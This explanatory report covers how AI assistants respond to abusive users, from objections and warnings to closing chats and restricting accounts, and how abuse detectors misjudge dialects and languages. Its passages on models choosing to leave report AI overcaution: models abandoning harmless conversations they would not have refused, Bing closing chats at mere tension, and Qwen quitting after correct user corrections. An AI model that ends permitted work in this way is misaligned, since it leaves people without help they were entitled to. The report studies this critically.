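Models differ widely in whether they object to abuse. At the most abusive point of the scripted conversations that Guey and colleagues ran, Claude Fable 5 set a boundary in 47 of 48 replies and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. A company that sets no policy of its own therefore adopts its model's default behavior, perhaps without noticing.

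There is little evidence that objecting reduces abuse. In the Alexa experiment, it did no better or worse than avoidance, and Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* that automated replies on Reddit didn't change whether people posted another insult in the following week. A designer can still choose objecting for other reasons, such as telling the user plainly that the remark was out of line or making a later warning fair.

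Much depends on how the assistant words its response. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot challenged people's choices in different tones, and some participants called it "snarky", "crass" or "rude". One found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote, and another felt that it wasn't doing what they had asked. Others couldn't take it seriously or began to doubt its competence. The comparison is loose because the chatbot was criticising decisions rather than insults, but looking less competent would be a particular problem for an assistant that has just broken someone's code.

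A good objection identifies the offensive words without judging the person who used them. "Please don't call me a moron" is easier to accept than "You're being abusive", and more likely to be accurate. The objection shouldn't claim that the assistant is hurt, which nobody can verify, or explain at length why respect matters. It also shouldn't make help depend on an apology. Saying "I'll fix the function once you say sorry" starts a contest over who gives in and delays the fix.

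An assistant can also go too far and fight back. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes research in which ChatGPT 4.0 took part in five filmed human arguments over parking spaces, to test whether it would respond to people's patterns of verbal conflict. A coding assistant has no reason to argue back. Even a witty comeback makes it an opponent, and the user's next message will then probably be about winning the argument.

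If the user drops the insults and sends the next error, the objection has probably worked, and the assistant should say no more about it. If the user writes back "Don't tell me how to talk" and forgets about the spreadsheet, the objection has become a distraction, and the assistant should return to the work without defending itself. If the user repeats the insult, a second objection would add little, because the user already knows that the assistant minds being spoken to this way.

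### Warning

None of the three older experiments tested a warning, so the best evidence still comes from social platforms, where warnings had a small effect that didn't last. What a warning can do more reliably is make a later penalty fair, because the user had a chance to avoid it. To give them that chance, it has to name the conduct, the consequence and the way to avoid the consequence:

"If you call me names again, this chat will close. Leave out the insults and I'll keep working on the function with you."

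By contrast, a programmer who reads "Continued inappropriate behaviour may lead to further action" can't tell whether the problem was the insult, the swearing at the crash or the impatience. They also don't know whether they could lose one reply or their account.

When the assistant objects or warns, it should describe the conduct specifically enough for the user to recognise it. It can refer to "calling me names" rather than "being negative", which would also cover a fair complaint about bad code. If the user has also been swearing at a spreadsheet, the assistant can add that this is fine.

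The product must carry out any consequence the AI warns about, and the warning should not make that consequence sound harsher than it is. If the user can continue in a new chat, the AI should say "this chat will close" rather than "I will stop helping you," which would be false. Vague threats alarm nervous users more than they should, and defiant users don't take them seriously enough.

When the assistant warns a user, it must ask for something the user can do at once. It can ask the user to leave out insults, which anyone can do apart from rare exceptions such as people with vocal tics, but it shouldn't ask the user to calm down, because nobody can do that on command. If the next message complains bitterly but contains no insult, the user has complied, and the assistant must not act on the warning, however rude the message feels.

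When there is any doubt, a short invitation to correct the assistant, such as "If I've misread this, tell me," is worth adding. It adds only one line and lets a moderator or translator explain that they were quoting an insult before they lose anything.

In the coding case, the assistant could reasonably answer "moron" with only the corrected function, object when the user writes "garbage", and warn the user after "a pathetic waste of electricity", making a serious attempt at a fix each time. It needn't begin by ignoring the insult in every conversation. A slur in the first message, before anything has gone wrong, can't come from frustration with the code, so the assistant can object immediately, though a warning would still be premature.

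The user's next message after a warning shows whether they understood it. "What did I do?" suggests that the conduct wasn't clear, and the assistant should explain it rather than treat the question as defiance. A user who writes "m0ron" has understood and is testing the limits. "Go on, then" without an insult is a dare, but it isn't what the user was warned about, so the assistant should answer with the next fix. If the user insults the assistant again, the product has to close the chat.

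## Pausing, ending the conversation and restricting the account

A model needs a tool to act on a warning that the chat will close, meaning a command it can output for the surrounding software to carry out. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reproduces the description Claude Opus 4 received of its tool, which "will close the conversation and prevent any further messages from being sent". A developer can also have a separate program monitor the conversation and lock it without the model's involvement.

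Models often write that they are ending a conversation when they have no tool for doing so. Guey and colleagues ran scripts in which the fifth turn was the most abusive. At that turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro used hard disengagement in half of its 48 replies, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the slightly older GPT-5.5. A company can therefore change how its product treats abusive users just by switching to a newer model.

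Telling users that a chat has ended when it is still open also treats them unequally. Those who believe the message leave without their answer, while those who ignore it and type again may well get one. If a product can't close chats, its developer should instruct the model never to say that it has closed one.

### What each step does to the user

| | Pause | Ending the conversation | Restricting the account |
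|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable trigger | Insults continue after an objection, and the exchange is getting nowhere | The user ignores a warning that the chat will close | The user keeps opening new chats only to abuse the assistant |
| What the user should see | The reason, and when the chat reopens | The reason, and how to carry on elsewhere | The reason, the length and how to appeal |
| What the user loses | Time | The thread, and any context they can't carry over | Every conversation, including unrelated work |
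| How to return | Wait | Start a new chat or edit an earlier message | Wait or appeal |

A pause preserves the conversation, but a long one can be harsher than ending it. A programmer locked out for a day can miss a deadline, while one whose chat ends but who can start a new one immediately loses a few minutes pasting in the code. For anger about a broken function, a pause of a few minutes is probably long enough, and anything much longer should count as a more severe response.

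When a conversation is ended, the user loses the least by editing an earlier message instead of starting a new chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that editing creates a new branch of the conversation from that point. The new branch keeps everything before the edited message and drops everything after it. The programmer could therefore delete "a pathetic waste of electricity" from the last message and resend it with the error report intact. That would recover nearly the whole session and remove that insult from what the model sees, though the programmer could also choose to leave the insult in. The closing notice should mention editing, because users who don't know about it can't benefit from it.

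According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, Claude's optional memory can carry context from an earlier chat into a new one. This could save the programmer some explaining, but it could also carry over a record of the quarrel. A developer should decide deliberately whether it does.

A programmer who has been clearly warned may insult the assistant again in a message that also reports a new error. The assistant can address the error in its final reply and then end the conversation. The user still gets the best fix available, the assistant follows through on its warning, and the user loses only the convenience of continuing in the same thread. Ending the conversation without addressing the error would add a penalty the user was not warned about.

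Restricting an account is a much more severe step than ending a conversation, and it should depend on a pattern across many chats, so a model that sees only one can't judge whether the user deserves it. A restriction might be warranted for someone who has had twenty chats closed in a week and asked for nothing in any of them. It isn't warranted for a programmer who swears at the assistant every day while getting work done, because each session still serves a purpose and a gentler step is still available.

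### How Claude got the ability to close a chat

Anthropic announced the feature on 15 August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer chat products. By October 2026 it also covered Claude Code, the company's tool for programming with an AI agent.

As Ensign and colleagues summarise them, the tool's instructions allow Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after redirection has failed and Claude has given an explicit warning. Claude must never use the tool in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, a mental health crisis or violent harm. If a user asks Claude to end the chat, Claude must check that they understand this is permanent.

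This sequence starts with redirection, moves to a warning and ends with closure. It resembles the order the proportionality test supports, but doesn't mention a plain objection.

The feature seems to have been hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes the reporter's attempt to provoke Claude into ending the conversation, but the model kept chatting. That was a single attempt with the earliest version, so it is weak evidence of how Claude behaves now. Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment and asked users to report surprising uses through the feedback button.

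### The 2026 rule against cruelty to models

In its first years, Anthropic had no rule about how people treat its models. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred users from bullying or harassing individuals but did not extend this protection to the assistant. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company announced this change on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November.

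A violation has to be both sustained and needless. One vicious message doesn't qualify because it isn't sustained, and an hour of hostile messages from a researcher testing how the model responds doesn't qualify because it has a purpose. The announcement exempts frustration, pushback, testing and dark creative themes, so the programmer in the coding case and the novelist who shouts at a fictional clerk are almost certainly not in violation.

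The rule is less clear about a user who gets useful work from Claude every day for a month but puts a slur in every message. The conversations have an obvious purpose but the slurs don't, and the wording doesn't settle whether the conversation or the abuse has to be needless. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that the announcement sets no precise threshold for when repeated behaviour becomes prohibited cruelty. Since the company also speaks of extreme cases, the narrower reading, that the conversation itself must be needless, seems more likely. Under that reading, this user would be rude but wouldn't be breaking the rules.

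The exemptions appear in the announcement, but the policy contains only the single line forbidding cruelty to models. Other sections of the policy do put exemptions next to the rules they limit. The section on computer systems permits authorised security research, and the one on disinformation permits clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. A user who reads only the policy would have to guess that dark fiction is allowed. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence to the policy.

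The policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including developers who build on Claude and their customers, but Anthropic's stated main response, ending the conversation, applies on Claude.ai and Claude Code. A developer whose customers talk to Claude through another app can't assume that abusive chats there will end automatically.

### Whether Anthropic can ban an abusive user

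Press reports disagreed from the first day about whether Anthropic would ban abusive users. Kimmins's report had a headline saying that Anthropic "bans users who bully its chatbot", while Sood found no explicit mention of bans. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it might ban repeat offenders' accounts. Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, contrasts a Decoder headline that being mean to Claude could now get an account suspended with Anthropic's statement that the main penalty is a closed conversation.

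Anthropic's policy allows it to ban someone for abusing Claude. Before the individual rules, the policy states that if Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. This sentence applies to every rule in the document, including the line about cruelty. Sood is right that the line itself doesn't mention a ban, but the rules around it don't either, because the penalties are all in the earlier sentence.

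Before the rule existed, the company could issue a warning, adjust a user's safety settings or suspend access under the 2023 policy. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the contract with each user, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract.

Anthropic's statements suggest that it will use this power with restraint. It has called ending conversations its primary response and limited the rule to extreme cases. These statements describe its intentions, but the text it can enforce is broader and allows action when Anthropic merely suspects that a user *may* have broken a rule. That standard is sensible for slowing down what looks like a spam operation but far too low for terminating someone's account over insults, since a fairly good detector of abuse can be wrong about half the time.

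A user whose chat is closed can open another within seconds, but one whose account is closed is barred from returning, because Anthropic's policy forbids getting around a ban with a new account or somebody else's. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling (slowing down or capping use) and limits that could fill the gap between these two measures, but the policy doesn't say what conduct triggers any of them. It also doesn't describe an appeal process. The email address it gives is for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, so a suspended user has to look elsewhere for a way to contest the decision.

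### Bing's early exits and a timed block

Microsoft's Bing chat had the ability to end conversations long before Claude did. Ensign and colleagues describe several triggers, including an automated classifier and an instruction telling the model to stop responding and end the conversation when in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that chats ended too often, which Ensign and colleagues think was probably because the feature served mainly to avoid controversial outputs from the model.

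In the coding case, Bing's instruction would have closed the chat very early, because there is already tension when the programmer writes that the damn thing still crashes. That complaint is fair, but an instruction triggered by tension doesn't distinguish an abusive user from one who is justifiably annoyed. Claude's instructions avoid this by requiring failed attempts at redirection first, so a user who returns to the task gives the model a reason to continue.

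Auren, also called Seren, is a subscription app for personal growth, built on Claude and closer to a companion than a work tool. In 2025 its model could block users for as long as it chose, including permanently. It tended to block users permanently only after abuse or serious violations of the app's terms. Timed blocks can be matched to the severity of the conduct more closely than a tool that only ends the conversation. But this power also lets one model, on the evidence of its own conversations, effectively ban a paying user who may have come to rely on the app. Letting the model choose blocks of up to a day, and having a person decide on longer ones, would keep most of the flexibility.

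### When models choose to leave

Claude's instructions restrict when it can end a conversation, a choice that models also make without much guidance. Ensign and colleagues studied how often models choose to leave. (Fish, a co-author, works for Anthropic, and Ensign was in its fellowship programme.) They gave models three ways to leave, or "bail": calling a tool, writing a phrase, or answering a question inserted into the chat about whether they wanted to leave.

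To estimate how often models would leave conversations in real use, researchers used WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT and similar models. Three open-weight models from different developers responded to each user message in turn. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method it had for leaving.

The researchers think these figures are too high because the inserted question produced false positives, which they put at 22%, and because the models were reading transcripts in which another model had written the earlier replies. In a separate check, reading such transcripts sometimes made models up to four times more likely to leave, and nobody knows why. After allowing for both problems, the estimate falls to between 0.06% and 7%, or from about one conversation in 1,700 to one in 14. A designer can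 conclude little from a range this wide except that the choice of model and the exact wording of the exit matter a great deal.

The researchers examined all 8,319 WildChat conversations that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose to leave when asked. Some involved abusive users, with "I hate you dumb AI you don't know anything" as the example, and others involved harmful requests. Qwen also left when a user insisted on playing the assistant, when the subject was disgusting, and when a user corrected a mistake. In some of the correction cases, the user was right, and Qwen accepted the correction, lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information and left.

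A model that is given a tool for ending abusive conversations might also use it for other reasons. Suppose a programmer insults a model while correctly pointing out that it has twice failed to fix a function. The model might end the conversation because of the insults or because it doubts that it can do better, and the two look identical from outside. If the reason is doubt, the model should instead admit the failure and suggest another way to get the function fixed. A developer can require the model to record why it ends a conversation, although models' accounts of their own reasons aren't always reliable.

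Refusing and leaving were also different behaviours. The researchers estimate that in up to 13% of the continued real conversations, a model left even though it would not have refused the request. Jailbreaks tended to make models leave more often, even though they reduce refusals. A company therefore can't learn how often its model would leave in response to harmless requests by testing only how often it refuses them.

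The 13% is partly an approximation. A model that calls the closing tool may output nothing else, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would have helped. For the tool and the phrase, they measured the refusal rate separately, with no exit on offer, and multiplied the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving. Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time and leaves 10% of the time. The estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. If the model leaves only when it would otherwise have refused, the true figure is zero. The estimate can also be too low, but only slightly in this example, because the true figure can't exceed the 10% of cases in which the model leaves.

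Ensign and colleagues also built BailBench, a test with ten prompts for each of 163 situations, and tried many more models on it. The median rate of leaving the conversation was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. Each test is a single message, and the researchers excluded abusive users for that reason, so these rates don't measure how models respond to repeated insults.

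The later study by Guey and colleagues covers repeated abuse, but it coded what models wrote and didn't give them a tool to end the conversation. Claude Fable 5 withdrew softly in 88% of its replies at the most abusive turn, and always left a way to resume. It's unknown whether it would have ended the conversation if it could. A study that combined the two designs, with scripted insults, a harmless task and a working exit tool, could test this.

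### A user at risk of self-harm

Closing a chat is most dangerous when the abusive user is in a crisis, and Anthropic directs Claude not to end conversations in which users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Even an ambiguous hint that a user is at risk should keep the thread open. The calculation used for suspected abuse applies here too, but the mistake to avoid is closing the chat on someone at risk. If the harm of that mistake is 999 times the benefit of closing the thread on someone who isn't at risk, the assistant has to be more than 99.9% sure that the user is safe before closing it. The ratio is invented, but the assistant would have to be nearly certain under any plausible one. This is a reason to prefer the instructions that Ensign and colleagues describe, which cover any *potential* self-harm, to the public wording about *imminent* risk. To decide whether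 a risk is imminent, a model has to make a clinical judgement from a few angry messages.

Some users will mention self-harm only to keep the chat open. If the assistant is fooled, an abusive conversation continues, which does little harm in a private chat unless the model has interests of its own. The assistant can still decline to discuss the insults. It shouldn't issue warnings about ending the chat to someone who may be in danger, because it would then have to either leave the warning unenforced or, worse, cut that person off.

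The exception also has to apply to the rest of the product. Anthropic's published exception concerns Claude's ability to end chats, and the usage policy has no equivalent for suspensions. A separate system that scans for abuse and restricts accounts overnight could cut off someone the model had been told to stay with. To prevent this, the provider should check recent conversations for signs of a crisis before any pause or restriction takes effect, and if it finds any, a person should make the decision. Every lock screen should also show how to reach emergency help, since the check will miss some people.

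### A half-finished agent task

An agent works through a task in many steps, changing files or using other services as it goes, so ending the session partway can leave the user worse off than before they asked for help. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename a database column that appears in twelve files, and the agent ends the session after changing seven. The program no longer runs. Similarly, if an agent books a flight and ends the session before booking the hotel, it has spent the user's money on a trip that is only partly arranged.

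Editing an earlier message after a conversation ends creates a new branch of the conversation, but the files on the computer stay as the agent left them unless the product restores them too. The agent in the new branch may treat the files as unchanged and repeat the same edits, so it should reread them before changing anything.

In a safer design, the agent closes the thread only after it has reached a stable point, by finishing or undoing the renaming, and listed what it changed, what remains and how to reverse the changes. The user should still be able to read and copy everything afterward. If the insults are a problem in the meantime, the product can hold back the user's messages until the agent is done, except for commands to stop. Those have to get through immediately, however rude they are, because a message like "stop, you idiot, that's the live database" can warn the agent of a serious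 mistake.

In long agent sessions, a model may forget the closing tool or the closing phrase, which Ensign and colleagues list as a drawback of both. It could presumably also forget the conditions attached to the tool, such as the duty to warn. The product's software should therefore enforce those conditions, for example by rejecting a request to close a thread in which no warning has appeared.

### The only way to reach a service

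A patient who insults a clinic's chatbot while trying to renew a prescription still needs the medicine. If the clinic has moved prescription requests into the chat, ending the conversation denies the patient a service. It is worse if a ban also blocks the patient from contacting human staff, as Proto's software allows.

A phone number in the closing notice is a safeguard only if the line is open at that time. If the medicine runs out on Saturday and the line reopens on Monday, the chatbot should submit the renewal and give the patient a reference number before it ends the chat or passes it to a person with a note about the abuse. It can also keep the chat open for that one request and decline everything else. English councils can similarly limit an abusive complainant to letters and still consider the complaint.

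Under Anthropic's usage policy, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before it leads to a decision to end someone's access to public benefits, essential services or a care programme. This rule covers eligibility decisions, and closing a chat isn't formally one of them. But if a claimant can apply only through the chat, shutting them out has much the same effect as turning them down. A public body should therefore let the bot end a single conversation if the user can still reach the service another way, and require a person to approve any restriction that would keep the user out the next day.

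### A shared account

A family, a classroom or a small office may share one account. If a teenager spends the evening abusing the assistant, suspending the account also locks out a parent who needs it for work in the morning. Ending the conversation affects only the thread where the abuse took place, which is one more reason to prefer it.

When a restriction seems necessary, the company should apply it to the individual's profile if the product has profiles. Otherwise, the company can first write to the account holder, describe the conduct and allow some time to deal with it. A reviewer can rarely disprove the excuse "It wasn't me", and on a shared account it will often be true. The company loses very little by sending a first notice, even when the excuse is false.

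Anthropic's rule against evading bans extends the effects of these mistakes to other people. It forbids giving a banned person access, so a parent who lets a banned teenager use the family account also breaks the policy, possibly without knowing about the ban.

Businesses that build on Claude face the same problem on a larger scale. Thousands of customers may reach the model through one company's access, and a few of them will be abusive. If Anthropic limited that access, it would also shut out the customers who had done nothing wrong. The business can usually tell its customers apart, so it is better placed to act and should have its own way to close a single customer's chat rather than leave this to Anthropic.

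## Treating languages and dialects alike

A business can apply the same escalation steps to all its customers and still treat them unequally. Its abuse detector may be less accurate in some languages than in others, and the same words can be friendly in one community and hostile in another.

### Five ways to misread a user

In African American English, a variety common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Remarks aimed at the listener are harder to interpret. "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to white Americans, but among African Americans it often signals banter, according to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance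 and colleagues, 2025), so a user who types it after a silly answer may be joking.

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them and now use these words with pride or affection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) quotes two sentences from an English test suite, "We fought hard for queer rights", which attacks no one, and "That's only natural for a queer like you", which is an attack.

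In some languages, a speaker can insult people without using rude words. The Japanese pronoun *kisama* means "you", but calling someone that is hostile. In Korean, leaving off the polite verb endings can offend a stranger. A filter that looks for swear words would miss both. A system can also mistake harmless speech for abuse, because people may drop the polite forms with software and mean nothing by it. A user who has been polite for an hour and drops them after the third crash is probably angry, but that isn't yet abuse.

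Many people mix languages in one sentence. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Singlish, spoken in Singapore, as an English-based creole that blends in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. A Singlish speaker who calls the assistant a "goondu" is calling it an idiot, but the word may not appear in the training data of a detector trained on standard English.

Spelling causes similar problems. Many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters and digits, a style called Arabizi. The insult *7mar* means "donkey", and the 7 stands for an Arabic letter with no Latin equivalent. A detector that recognizes the word only in Arabic script will miss it.

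### Early measurements

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It misclassified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans.

The labels were part of the problem. In a separate experiment, annotators said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect, this fell to 33.1%. Some of the tweets labelled offensive were therefore probably harmless, yet flagging them counted as correct. With better labels, the gap might have been larger.

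For *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues had native speakers write hateful and harmless test sentences in ten languages. They used these to test a multilingual model they had trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sentences containing swearing in Spanish, 8% in Polish, 39% in Arabic and 43% in Hindi.

Another of their tests contains abuse aimed at objects, which is closer to the case of the programmer who swears at a crash. The model wrongly flagged 12% of these sentences in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 51% in Hindi. It had not been trained on labelled hate speech in any of the three languages, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the differences.

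The model missed more hateful sentences when the spelling was unusual, catching 61% of those in Arabizi compared with 86% of those in accepted alternative spellings of Arabic. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six kinds of multilingual test to a Hindi suite, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

### Newer models

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. The table shows results for the two largest, both guard models, which developers use to screen what people write to an AI. The harmless sentences deliberately resembled hateful ones, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, so the false-flag rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary conversation. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or open insults.

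| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

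The misses differ greatly between languages, but the false flags differ no more than chance would produce. Even if a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 sentences in each, the best and worst results would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. An older kind of toxicity classifier in the same study showed a real gap in false flags, from 39% in Dutch to 62% in Mandarin.

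Hindi looks like the best-treated language if one checks only the false flags. In fact both guard models flagged a smaller share of its sentences than in any other language, whether harmless or hateful. Native speakers could tell the two apart quite well, so the sentences weren't simply unclear. (All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. They tested none of its products.)

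Sabadin and colleagues also found that the gap between languages grew as guard models became more capable, because Arabic and Hindi gained least. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this holds for larger general-purpose models. It reports F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of hateful messages caught. Before any extra training, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did best in all eight languages and varieties, with scores ranging only from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. SeaLLM, a much smaller model, ranged from 55 in Tamil to 74 in Vietnamese. Even so, models generally did worst on sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it, so they may still misjudge the forum moderator.

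Training for particular languages can help a lot. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model for English and ten Indian languages, scored 89.1 on users' messages in English and averaged 87.9 in the others. *LionGuard 2* (2025), built for Singapore, scored 87.1 on Singlish and lost only 1.5 points when its developers added random misspellings and changes to case and punctuation. OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 64.0 to 52.2 on the same texts.

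Dialect remains a problem within English. Dorn and colleagues tested how well models recognise emotions in tweets from Los Angeles. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Three African American annotators who knew the dialect decided the correct answers for the second group, which is a small panel for such a subjective question. If the result holds more widely, a company that uses a model like this to spot angry users would put many Black users closer to a warning from the start.

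Most detectors fail to recognize reclaimed uses of slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the judgments of eight AI systems and Perspective with those of annotators from the communities concerned, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On posts containing the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly every system. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it for requests to an AI rather than social media posts.

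Nearly all these tests concern hate speech or general safety. Calling an assistant a moron isn't hate speech, so the figures show where detectors perform poorly but don't measure how often they would misclassify an insult to an assistant.

### How a small gap grows

Suppose that a ladder ends a ten-turn conversation once the detector has flagged three of the user's messages. The user is never abusive, but each message has a probability q of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the probability of a wrongful ending is:

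P = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ − 10q(1 − q)⁹ − 45q²(1 − q)⁸

The subtracted terms are the probabilities of no flags, exactly one and exactly two. With a false-flag rate of 1%, the ladder wrongly ends about 11 of 100,000 harmless conversations. With a rate of 3%, it wrongly ends about 277, so a threefold difference in false-flag rates produces about a 24-fold difference in wrongly ended conversations.

This happens because a wrongful ending requires three errors. When q is small, P is roughly 120q³, since there are 120 ways to choose three turns out of ten. Tripling q therefore multiplies P by slightly less than 27. A threefold gap is realistic, given that Sap and colleagues found a fivefold gap between two varieties of English.

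The number of flags required makes a large difference:

| Flags needed to end the conversation | Wrongful endings per 100,000 at 1% | Wrongful endings per 100,000 at 3% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,562 | 26,258 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 427 | 3,451 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 11 | 277 | 24 |

Requiring more flags increases the ratio between the groups but protects both. A company that went back to one flag because the ratio looked fairer would wrongly end almost a hundred times as many conversations in the group it wanted to help.

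In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because people keep their dialect from one message to the next. Suppose the 1% rate comes entirely from 2% of conversations, in which the detector wrongly flags half of the messages. The ladder then wrongly ends about 1,890 of 100,000 conversations. If the 3% rate likewise comes from 6% of conversations, the ladder wrongly ends about 5,670. The ratio is back to three, but both groups have many more conversations wrongly ended than they would if the errors were independent.

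An overall error rate can hide differences between languages. Suppose that 95% of harmless conversations are in a language with a 1% false-flag rate and 5% are in one with a 3% rate. The average is 1.1%, which looks fine, but if errors are independent, more than half of the wrongful endings fall on the smaller group. According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act requires the services it covers to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, but a single figure for all languages would not show these differences.

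Missed abuse compounds too. If a detector missed insults as often as Qwen3Guard 8B missed hate in the test, and its errors were independent, it would flag three insults in a row 76% of the time in English and about 1% of the time in Hindi. The rule would therefore rarely apply to abusive users who write in Hindi.

### Three meanings of consistency

A company that promises to treat all languages consistently could mean that:

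1. the same words trigger the same step
2. equally severe abuse triggers the same step
3. wrongful endings are equally common, as a share of the harmless conversations in each language.

The first is the easiest to explain and check, but it conflicts with the second whenever the same words differ in force. A rule that treats every "You're a fool" alike must either penalise banter or let a real insult pass. Translating a list of abusive words doesn't help, because the hostile Japanese pronoun *kisama* translates as "you".

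The first can conflict with the third as well. If the AI objects to every use of "ass", the rule is the same for everyone, but speakers of African American English will trigger it more often without abusing anybody. If the AI ends the conversation instead of objecting, they will also lose more conversations.

The second and third of these conflict when the detector is weaker in one language. Suppose it catches 90% of severe insults in both English and Hindi, but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in English and 3% in Hindi. The company makes the Hindi detector more cautious to bring its false-flag rate down to 1%, which also lowers the share of severe insults it catches to 60%. If errors are independent, conversations are now wrongly ended equally often in both languages, but three severe insults in a row end the conversation 73% of the time in English and 22% of the time in Hindi.

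A better detector can bring the second and third closer together. It can't reconcile the first with the second, because the words really do mean different things. So a designer should write the ladder around severity and give up on identical treatment of identical words. When the second and third conflict over ending a conversation, the third should usually win, since a wrongful ending can cost someone their work while a missed insult in a private chat costs little. (Even perfect detection wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because a model may answer the same abuse differently in different languages, which Guey and colleagues tested in English and Chinese.)

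### Separate thresholds

The simplest remedy is to set a higher flagging threshold for some languages. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A shared threshold of 0.5 would flag the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a related fault, in which non-Latin script alone raises a model's "unsafe" score. Its developers built training data to remove this fault. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), an entry in a contest to recognise reclaimed slurs, uses separate thresholds for English, Spanish and Italian.

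Moving a threshold works only if the detector ranks messages well. A standard measure is the probability that it scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 84% in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi. In Arabic and Hindi, a higher threshold would mostly replace false flags with missed abuse. By contrast, *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that Perspective ranked messages correctly 83% of the time on one set of test sentences. It still missed 75% of the hateful ones, while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would probably have helped.

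Separate thresholds for dialects are harder to defend. To apply one, a company would have to guess from people's writing whether they speak African American English, which comes close to guessing their race. Training a detector that doesn't need this guess would be better. It is also not obvious which threshold to apply to a sentence that mixes English, Malay and Hokkien.

### Severity scales from native speakers

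Giving equally severe abuse the same response in every language and dialect requires a way to compare severity. A company can ask native speakers to rate typical insults in context, from mild to extreme, and base its escalation steps on those ratings rather than on translations of English words. Chua and colleagues provide two levels of severity for hateful and sexual content in their Singapore benchmark but none for insults, though an escalation policy for abuse would need them.

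Native speakers will also disagree. In the suites that Sabadin and colleagues used, French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. A wide spread of ratings suggests that a phrase is too ambiguous to justify more than an objection.

Putting the agreed definitions into a model's instructions isn't enough. When Chance and Chang did this for reclaimed slurs, four systems moved closer to the annotators, but two others got worse. One of the four, ShieldGemma, improved its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. The researchers attribute this to the model scoring everything lower, which also raises the risk of missing real attacks.

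For an assistant, many reclaimed slurs are easier to handle than they are on social media. Abuse has to be directed at the assistant, so "We fought hard for queer rights" isn't abuse, whoever wrote it. It is harder to judge a user who greets the assistant affectionately with a slur. The assistant can't know whether the user belongs to the group, and it shouldn't ask. If nothing else in the message is hostile, it can continue the conversation.

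### Human review

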